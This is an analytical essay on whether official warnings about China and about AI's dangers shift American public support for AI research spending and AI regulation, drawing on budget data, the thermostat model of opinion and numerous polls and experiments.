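| After the alarm fades | $10bn | $12bn | −2 |

After the new budget, people want total spending to be $3 billion higher than they did at the start. But support for more spending has fallen from 2 to 1, so a pollster who asked only before the warning and after the new budget might conclude that the warning had failed. By the last stage, people want cuts. This stage could arrive quickly, because concern about terrorism usually faded within a week of an alert, while budgets run for at least a year.

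Few people have an exact spending figure in mind, so Wlezien used a survey question that asks whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount. He subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little". For defence, he measured the Soviet threat by how many more Americans disliked the Soviet Union than liked it. He then examined how these figures changed each year from 1977 to 1991.

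His estimates fit the model well. When net dislike of the Soviet Union rose by 10 points, net support for more defence spending rose by about 6.6 points that year and another 6 points the next. Each 1 percent increase in the defence budget, after inflation, lowered net support by 2.7 points. Raising the budget by about an extra 4.7 percent would therefore have met all the demand created by the greater sense of threat.

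The results are based on only 15 years of data and concern dislike of a rival rather than official warnings. Americans could have grown more hostile to the Soviet Union because of what it did, such as invading Afghanistan in 1979, whatever their government said. But the results show that a sense of threat can raise demand for defence spending, and that higher spending can then reduce that demand.

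Bauer had instead suggested in 1958 that people's behaviour tends to change their attitudes more than the reverse. If the same is true of governments, a new programme could win people over and raise the level of spending they prefer. Wlezien's figures suggest that for defence, any such effect was smaller than the fall in demand.

People paid much less attention to civilian budgets. Wlezien found that the public responded to total spending on education, health, welfare, the environment and big cities, but not to the individual budgets, with the possible exception of welfare. Even the response to the total was weak, at 0.18 points for each 1 percent. He attributed this to people hearing little about the budgets of particular social programmes. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, he and Stuart Soroka describe television and newspaper coverage as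 the signal from which people learn which way policy is moving.

In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue that the model fits issues that divide the parties, but that opinion on other issues follows different patterns. Public spending on AI could belong in either group, because both American parties speak of a race with China but disagree about how to win it.

### What the 2021 commission asked for

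The NSCAI, an official US commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that a lack of urgency was dangerous given China's state-directed progress, and that relying on private companies would not win the competition. In its *Funding Recommendation Table*, it asked for $2 billion for civilian AI research in the 2022 fiscal year, doubling every year to reach $32 billion in 2026. It also asked for $8.2 billion for a new National Defense Education Act. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commission called for $40 billion immediately as a "modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions to come.

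The government's own figures for AI research are in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report of the programme that coordinates federal computing research. It lists projects that are mainly about AI separately from the AI part of other projects. Adding the two and leaving out the Pentagon gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Commission's target for civilian AI research | Civilian AI research funding |
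|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8bn | $3.1bn (actual) |
| 2025 | $16bn | $3.3bn (estimate) |
| 2026 | $32bn | $2.2bn (president's request) |

Civilian funding in 2025 was about a fifth of the target. It had still grown a good deal since 2020, when the commission counted just under $1 billion in government spending, though some of the growth may come from agencies labelling more of their research as AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the commission's successor, complained that funding fell far short of the $32 billion target (SCSP, 2024).

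The $2.2 billion for 2026 is what President Trump requested, not what Congress provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* shows that Congress rejected most of his proposed cuts to science. Congress gave the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research on AI, 3 percent less than in 2025 but more than twice what Trump requested. Civilian AI research in 2026 therefore probably received closer to 2025's $3.3 billion, or about a tenth of the commission's target.

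The request is still revealing because the administration that made it was also warning that America had to win the AI race. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the budget would keep the foundation's funding for AI and quantum technology at current levels. According to NITRD's later figures, however, the request would have cut the foundation's AI research funding from $890 million to $517 million. Most of that reduction would have come from projects only partly about AI, but projects mainly about AI would also have lost a quarter of their funding.

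A government can believe its own warning about a rival and still not spend much on research, because the warning does not determine whether the government or private investors should pay. NITRD describes federal AI research as a complement to what companies invest, and the White House's plan for winning the AI race relied heavily on removing obstacles for those companies.

For 2027, the White House again proposed cutting civilian research funding, this time by 10 percent, while spending $1.2 billion on AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*).

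### Military budgets

The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported. It is hard to tell how close the Pentagon came. NITRD's tables show about $850 million of defence AI research in 2025, but they cover only computing research that agencies report to NITRD, and much military AI is part of weapons projects.

Requests for drones and other autonomous systems have been far larger. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them in 2027. The 2027 request included up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. The requests cover aircraft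 and other hardware as well as AI, so they are not directly comparable with the commission's $8 billion.

Congress has not fully backed the request. Most of the money for DAWG depended on a separate reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass without the 60 votes it usually needs (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). By June, senators responsible for spending doubted there would be such a bill (Novelly, *'A terrible risk'*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's proposal for 2027, which it was still drafting in mid-November, contains an additional $3 billion for DAWG (*Defense, 2027*). That is a large increase for an office that had $225.9 million, but a small fraction of the request.

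Military AI is nonetheless faring better than civilian AI research, which fits a wider pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president's 2026 budget request would shift research money from civilian agencies to the military.

Officials' reasons for the drone money had little to do with an AI race. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the request, pointed to Ukraine, where drones were already fighting drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cited China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with changes in technology and the lessons of recent fighting. Weapons that work in a current war may persuade legislators more easily than a commission's forecast, much as Sputnik did in 1957.

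### Whether voters asked for the money

Public opinion may have helped military AI, but there is little evidence that official warnings created public demand for it. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the official's message did not measurably increase support for investment in military AI. Yeung and Xu's warnings about China slightly raised support for military spending, but their survey did not cover AI research. Neither experiment isolated the effect of an official warning on support for public AI funding or tested whether public support changed government budgets.

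The thermostat model gives different predictions for the two kinds of budget. If the commission made people want more spending on civilian AI research, a large part of that demand should have gone unmet, because the commission didn't get most of the money it sought. But Wlezien found that people barely noticed the budgets of individual social programmes, and AI research is a much smaller item than education or health, spread over more than a dozen agencies. Most voters probably don't know whether spending on it rose or fell, which would leave legislators free to ignore the target.

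Military spending is easier to notice. If Congress approved a very large increase, demand for more should fall, even among people who still saw China as a threat. The Pentagon's request alone should not have this effect, because Wlezien found that people responded to the money Congress approved and not separately to what presidents had requested. His estimates can't be used to predict how far demand would fall. The Pentagon's total request for 2027 was 42 percent larger than its 2026 budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). At 2.7 points for each 1 percent, an increase of that size would lower net support by more than 100 points, which is implausible on a scale from −100 to +100.

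## Does competition with China weaken support for AI regulation?

American politicians use the race with China to argue for looser regulation as well as more spending. They reason that US rules bind American developers but not Chinese ones. If voters accept this argument, a warning about a rival should make them less willing to regulate AI. In most polls, large majorities still choose rules or caution, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. Very few pollsters have tested whether the argument changes people's minds.

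### The case against rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), quotes many versions of the argument that regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same year, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and argued that state AI laws could harm the economy and national security.

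Abiri identifies and disputes three premises behind the argument: that a lead in AI will last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the security a country gains by leading outweighs the risks of getting there.

Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, to arrive soon and give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. If they are right, a lead of a few months could decide the contest. Regulation could slow American companies, because safety tests before release take time and companies may have to satisfy different laws in many states. Restraint by one side may also achieve little. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". People can accept this argument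 and still think safety is important, because the winning country could set the rules afterwards.

The argument that regulation would hurt the United States in its competition with China is strongest against a rule that would delay every advanced American model and that China would not copy, and much weaker against one that takes developers little time, such as a duty to report accidents.

### Abiri's reply

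Abiri calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation does not deliver it.

First, he argues that leads in AI are short. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Second, he argues that good rules don't have to slow companies much and can help them by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows. Third, he thinks deregulation creates its own security threats. Without safeguards, AI would first make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually escape human control. If each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the other, both become less safe.

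Opponents of regulation can reply to the first point that if America is only a little ahead, it has no time to spare. To answer this, Abiri has to show that a short lead is of little use while it lasts, which people who expect AGI soon would deny. The second point relies on research on regulation and innovation, much of which concerns environmental rules. Studies of those rules generally find small effects on competitiveness, but an AI company waiting for permission to release a model is in a different position from a car maker facing emissions limits.

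The third point is the most persuasive, though it is a better argument for rules in every leading country than for rules in America alone. If dangerous abilities spread as quickly as Abiri says, a terrorist who can't get help from an American model may soon be able to get it from a foreign one. American rules could still delay this, because the most advanced models are often American and the White House expects foreign adversaries to have the same abilities soon afterwards.

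China also regulates AI more than Cruz's argument implies. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments, although the government dropped a proposal to license every service in advance. But those rules enforce "core socialist values", so they are poor evidence that China would accept the safety tests that American campaigners want.

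### How companies promoted the race

The AI industry also helped develop this argument. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That same year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

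Companies soon also cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race in 2025. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies it said would help China gain "global AI superiority".

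These companies had an obvious interest in the argument, but that does not make it wrong. Transformer's article also comes from one side of the dispute. Much of it draws on research its author helped write, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks.

The article has better evidence of how often companies made the argument than of how much difference it made. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But Mediaite's *Vast Majority of Trump Base Supports AI ‘Guardrail’ Regulation* reports that in 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1, even though the ban's supporters said that America would lose to China without it. The argument about China was evidently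 not enough to save the ban, though senators were voting on who may regulate AI, not on how strict the rules should be.

An experiment on legislators also suggests that the China story attracts no more interest than other stories about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators about AI, with the content chosen at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as one about competition with China or one about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with basic information about the organisation that sent the email. Messages about economic and geopolitical issues did no better than messages about social and ethical ones. However, the researchers measured clicks and webinar registrations, so the experiment cannot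 show whether the China story made anyone vote against a rule.

By May 2026 the official message had become less consistent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Trump, who had at first favoured light regulation to beat China, was reportedly considering government oversight of new models.

### What voters choose

In April 2026 Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less favourable than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the firm had asked 2,299 voters a similar question, in which the stated drawback was that American companies would become less competitive globally, and majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules. Most voters in the earlier survey also wanted America to keep its lead and slow China down,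 so they were willing to give up something they valued, in line with what Pew Research Center (2026) and RAND found about American leadership in AI.

The majority was larger in a Fox News poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats were more cautious than Republicans, but majorities in both parties chose the careful approach. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, using a random sample from a national voter file.

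The most lopsided figures come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more caution in AI development. In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels. It found that 78 percent chose mandatory safety and security standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. Democrats favoured the standards by 82 to 7 percent and Republicans by 77 to 9.

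The AI Policy Institute's best-known result comes from a choice between two options, neither of which mentions China, speed or innovation. The full wording appears in its *AI Toplines* (2026). The first option, which 78 percent chose, would make companies protect their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as AI helping someone to build biological weapons or escaping human control. The second would impose no requirements on AI systems and make users responsible for any illegal activity. The 78 percent were therefore not rejecting the argument about the race with China, although the institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached".

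Another question in the survey is a much closer test, because it gave voters short versions of both kinds of official warning. They read that some leaders in the executive branch wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials had more recently expressed concern that advanced models could create serious national security risks. Asked which approach they preferred, 69 percent chose a focus on safety review and 19 percent chose a focus on opportunity. Safety review had the support of 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans.

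Support varied when the institute asked about individual proposals and gave arguments on both sides. Mandatory safety tests before release had 71 percent support. Government testing of advanced models for national security risks had 59 percent support, the lowest among eight questions about federal oversight, with 23 percent opposed. That question included critics' warnings that testing could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American development. A separate question about shared international safety standards did mention China, citing opponents' fear that agreements would slow America "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The standards had 55 percent support, with 26 percent opposed. Among Republicans, 49 percent supported them and 33 percent were opposed.

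TIME reported on the institute's earlier poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024, in which 75 percent of each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen still cited this result in its *AI Polling Memo* (April 2026) as proof that Americans "overwhelmingly reject" competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated. But the careful option meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against America, so people could have chosen it because they were worried about China.

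In the Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) describes a poll in which more Americans supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than believed it important for America to lead China in technology. These appear to be separate opinions, and the same person can hold both, so the comparison does not show which one people would give up if they had to choose. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, commissioned the poll.

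### How wording produces a majority

An option can win a poll easily because the alternative is unattractive. The AI Policy Institute tested a temporary ban on building more powerful AI against two alternatives. The ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17 percent but lost to mandatory standards by 66 to 21 percent. The description of the ban was practically the same both times, so its support fell because voters had a better alternative. The 78 percent who preferred standards to no regulation may likewise include many people who would choose lighter rules if the poll offered them.

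Support also tends to be high when a question mentions no drawback, because respondents then have little reason to object. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of 1,690 adults supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.

Even when a survey question states the downside of each option, one downside can be worse than the other. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 58 percent wanted the government to prioritize workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited technology companies' profits. Only 20 percent preferred incentives that would help America outcompete the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". The first option would limit companies' profits, while the second would eliminate voters' jobs, so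 the result is weak evidence of how much people value outcompeting other countries.

Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) includes a question more favourable to the race argument. It asked in March whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China" to take the lead in AI. Forty-three percent chose limited regulation, 33 percent chose strict regulation, and 23 percent were not sure. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) adds that 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats thought limited regulation was riskier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

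| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | What the question said about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | Nothing |
| Fox News, careful or rapid development | about 80% | about 20% | Speed keeps America ahead of countries like China |
| AI Policy Institute, safety review or opportunity | 69% | 19% | Some leaders want to stay ahead of foreign competitors |
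| AI Policy Institute, international standards | 55% | 26% | China may continue without restrictions |
| Napolitan News Service, bigger risk | 43% | 33% | Strict rules might let China lead |

The cautious side leads in every poll, but naming China cannot explain why its lead varies so much. Fox News named China and still found about 80 percent for caution. Its question offered a "careful" approach, which few people oppose, and did not mention regulation, whereas Napolitan News Service described the rules as "strict" and named no harm that weak rules might cause. Napolitan also asked about risk rather than policy, and someone could fear strict rules more than weak ones but still want moderate rules.

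Sponsors can influence results through such choices without falsifying anything. The AI Policy Institute and the Human Artistry Campaign both want more regulation, and their questions tend to favour it. But Gallup found a similar pattern in its work with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists largely to help America win technological competition. Americans wanted their country to advance in AI and also gave priority to keeping safety rules. This sponsor had less reason to want that answer, so the preference for rules is probably real. However, a figure like 78 percent overstates how firmly people would support the rules if they had obvious drawbacks.

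### Whether the argument changes minds

None of these polls measured the same opinion with and without the race argument, so they cannot show whether it weakens support for regulation.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI. The share who preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in America fell from 66 to 50 percent, and the share who preferred policies that allow it rose from 19 to 33 percent.

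This poll is the best evidence that the argument about competition with China can change opinion on AI rules. The change was much larger than the effects of most warnings about China, but the poll may overstate it. It had no comparison group, and repeating a question after several others about China gives people a strong hint that they should change their answer. Respondents also didn't hear the case for regulation before the question was repeated. Even so, half of them still wanted limits.

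Support for regulation seems to hold up better when people hear both sides. In August 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults briefings and arguments for and against several AI policies, after experts from each side had checked the material. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating AI in areas such as hiring and healthcare convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end 79 percent supported requiring such systems to pass a government test before use, including 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats.

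The Maryland researchers had found 81 percent support for the same policy in March 2024. Support had barely changed in their second survey, more than a year later. That survey began about a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which contained a prominent official warning about a rival. However, many respondents had probably not heard of the plan, and other news about AI could have offset any effect it had. The policy also concerned decisions about jobs and loans, and few people would expect testing in those areas to affect competition with China.

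The survey presented the argument about rivals more directly in its questions on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Most respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an advantage if America restrained itself. Yet 74 percent supported a treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024, so some respondents supported it despite finding the arguments against it convincing.

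No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people a message about Chinese AI and then measured their support for AI rules. The arms-race experiment that GovAI describes measured support for military investment and for cooperation with China, not for rules on companies. The polls therefore show how people choose when a pollster tells them about the trade-off, but not how an official warning affects that choice.

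Researchers could run such an experiment cheaply by showing one group an official's warning that regulation will let China win, a second group the same warning with a reply, and a third group neither. If the true effect is close to the 16-point fall that America's New Majority Project recorded, 250 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. A much smaller effect would need a far larger sample.

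### Safety and innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, a survey method based on random assignment, to study which kind of AI regulation people want. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features a computer combines at random. Each proposal here had three features: its purpose (to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who would develop the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Because of the random mixing, the safety and innovation proposals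 were similar on average in every other respect, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must have been the reason.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Since they chose one proposal from each pair, safety proposals won about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent. The gaps between government and company rules, and between international and national ones, were about a quarter as large.

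The figure of 12 points understates how people chose when they actually had to decide between safety and innovation. In about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not favour either. All of the gap came from the other 57 percent:

12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 21 points

People preferred safety proposals to innovation proposals by roughly 60 to 40 when choosing directly between them. This is a clear preference, but far smaller than 78 to 8. Both proposals were forms of regulation, described in similarly neutral words. People rated the innovation proposals above the middle of the scale on average, and many who preferred safety did not find innovation unacceptable.

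The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China it was too small to be statistically significant. Americans were among the most inclined to put safety first, even though their leaders often talk about the AI race. This does not show that they had rejected the race argument, because none of the proposals mentioned a rival or the possibility that a country would lose its lead by putting safety first.

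Rivalry may have more influence on whether people want international rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are protecting their country's position. Other differences between these two countries and the rest could also explain the results, since the study included no other leading AI powers.

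People with degrees, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else did. Most politicians and officials belong to this group, so they may be more receptive to the race argument than voters are.

### Rules presented as security

Competition with China is an argument for rules that are meant to slow China down. Under President Biden, the American government restricted China's access to advanced chips largely because officials feared that China would overtake the United States in AI. Anthropic then called for tighter export controls, while the chip maker Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

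The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports 60 to 66 percent support for three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, based on a June survey of 1,023 likely voters. Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to all three bills. The gap was widest for the MATCH Act, which would require allies to match American controls on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. 77 percent of Republicans supported it, compared with 59 percent of Democrats.

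The institute's other survey that month shows how the parties' positions change with the purpose of a rule:

| Policy | All voters, for and against | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review rather than a focus on opportunity | 69–19 | 74% | 62% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78–8 | 82% | 77% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | 70–14 | 65% | 71% |
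| National-security testing before release | 59–23 | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 64–16 | 61% | 72% |

The institute's figures show a 12-point party gap on safety review, the question that mentioned foreign competitors. The institute nevertheless describes party differences as negligible and the 11-point gap on export controls, which runs in the other direction, as the widest in the survey. With about 350 supporters of each party and some allowance for weighting, the margin of error on a party gap is roughly 10 points, so the smaller gaps in the table may be chance. The overall pattern is still plausible, since Republicans were also more supportive of all three chip bills in the separate survey.

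Testing and cybersecurity requirements take developers time and money, but officials can present them as protection against foreign enemies. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81 percent of 750 Republican voters said the government should be able to delay the release of an AI system if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. The sponsor favours AI regulation, and the question assumes that experts have already found the danger, which makes delay easy to support. Still, the result suggests that many Republicans will accept a rule that slows an American company if the reason is security. The Human Artistry Campaign has also invoked China to argue for copyright protection. In its 2025 poll of Trump voters, according to Mediaite, 80 percent feared that adversaries such as China were exploiting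 American content to train their AI.

A warning about China could therefore reduce support for safety reviews while increasing support for export controls.

People who worry that rules would bind only America may want to bind China too, rather than give up the rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm ran in July and August 2026 to develop messages in favour of AI safety. Some conservative men feared nothing would make China restrain itself if America did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is, but 77 percent of the Republicans in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China. However, 74 percent of respondents in the America's New Majority Project survey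 did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI development, so support for a real treaty would probably depend on whether America could check that China was complying.

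## Do warnings about AI's dangers raise support for regulation?

Warnings about China give voters a reason to accept looser rules on AI, but warnings about AI's own dangers should increase support for regulation, since people who fear a technology usually want it controlled. Experiments confirm that warnings about AI's dangers make people more worried. There is less evidence that they increase support for regulation, and it suggests a small effect, perhaps because most people already want regulation. Researchers have mostly tested headlines, articles and campaign messages rather than government warnings.

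### How fear appeals work

A "fear appeal" is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential theory of why some fear appeals work and others fail. According to Witte, people who hear a warning judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they lose interest. If it alarms them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. People who believe that the recommended response will work, and that they can carry it out, act to reduce the danger. Those who don't believe this try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

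A smoker who is warned about lung cancer can give up cigarettes, but a voter who is warned that humans may lose control of AI can't do anything comparable alone. The voter can support a law, but it will reduce the danger only if legislators pass it, regulators can enforce it and developers in other countries don't carry on regardless. According to Witte's theory, someone who finds the warning convincing but doubts that governments can manage any of this may prefer not to think about it.

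In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with about 27,000 participants. They estimated that fear appeals change attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would raise support for a policy from 50 percent to about 61 percent. Fear appeals worked better when they included advice on what to do, as Witte's theory predicts. But they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, so avoidance may be rarer than the theory implies.

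Experiments may understate how often people avoid warnings, though, because participants have to look at the message to finish the survey. Much of the research is also about health, where people protect themselves by changing their own habits, so it is only a rough guide to what they will ask of a government.

### Headlines, articles and campaign messages

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future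 Scenarios*, a summary by the University of Zurich, the researchers' employer, reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but that they remained much more concerned about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses.

A few headlines can therefore make people see AI as more of a threat, and a government warning about loss of control probably won't distract them from other harms. But these findings are about worry and don't show whether anyone came to want more regulation. Participants also read news headlines rather than government statements.

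An experiment from May 2024 did measure support for regulation. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length about possible harms in the same areas, such as serious errors, more surveillance and students who never learn to write. A comparison group read only the definition. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from that group's average on a seven-point scale.

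| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care and other areas of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support the further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |
| How important is it for the federal government to regulate AI? | No clear change | +0.21 |

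Support for regulation rose by 0.21 points, with a margin of error of about 0.16. This increase is roughly 0.12 standard deviations, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The article reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it increased support for regulating it. The effect on regulation may have been smaller because many people already considered regulation very important, or because some decided that AI was dangerous but not that the federal government should regulate it.

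The article about benefits made people keener on AI but did not reduce their support for regulation. If official messages work in the same way, the White House's promise of a "golden age" in its AI Action Plan should do little to weaken support for regulation. The plan's warnings about a race may have a different effect.

The estimates may be biased because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group had no article to read. The comparison group ended up with 1,330 people, against 877 who read about the risks. If the groups were the same size at the start, about a third of those who received the warning were lost from the sample, and those who remained may have cared more about AI to begin with. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers also removed hasty readers from the group that read about benefits, and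 that group became no more favourable to regulation.

The researchers did not attribute their article to a government, and they recommended that others test trusted and distrusted messengers. The article focused on everyday harms rather than extinction. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues had tested a much shorter warning, a single sentence with a picture, which included the claim that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Among people who saw it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no message.

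Extinction also did badly as a theme in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which compared 18 messages about AI. There were three messages on each of six subjects: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity). To find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

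Such rankings are relative. Participants always had to call one message the least compelling, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people on its own. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure support for regulation. They also compared themes and styles of argument rather than messengers, so their test does not show how people would respond to a message from a government.

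They also work on AI campaigns and want to mobilise the public. But they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. Their explanation, which resembles Witte's account of avoidance, is that people push away reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The rankings fit this explanation, but they would look the same if people simply thought extinction was unlikely.

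The result on weapons may be more useful to governments. Messages about weapons did moderately well overall and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Warnings about the biological and chemical weapons that the White House mentions in its Action Plan may therefore persuade Republicans better than warnings about loss of control.

### The warnings of September 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of extinction warnings had not mobilised the public. Ten months later, such warnings dominated the world's news for a week, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026).

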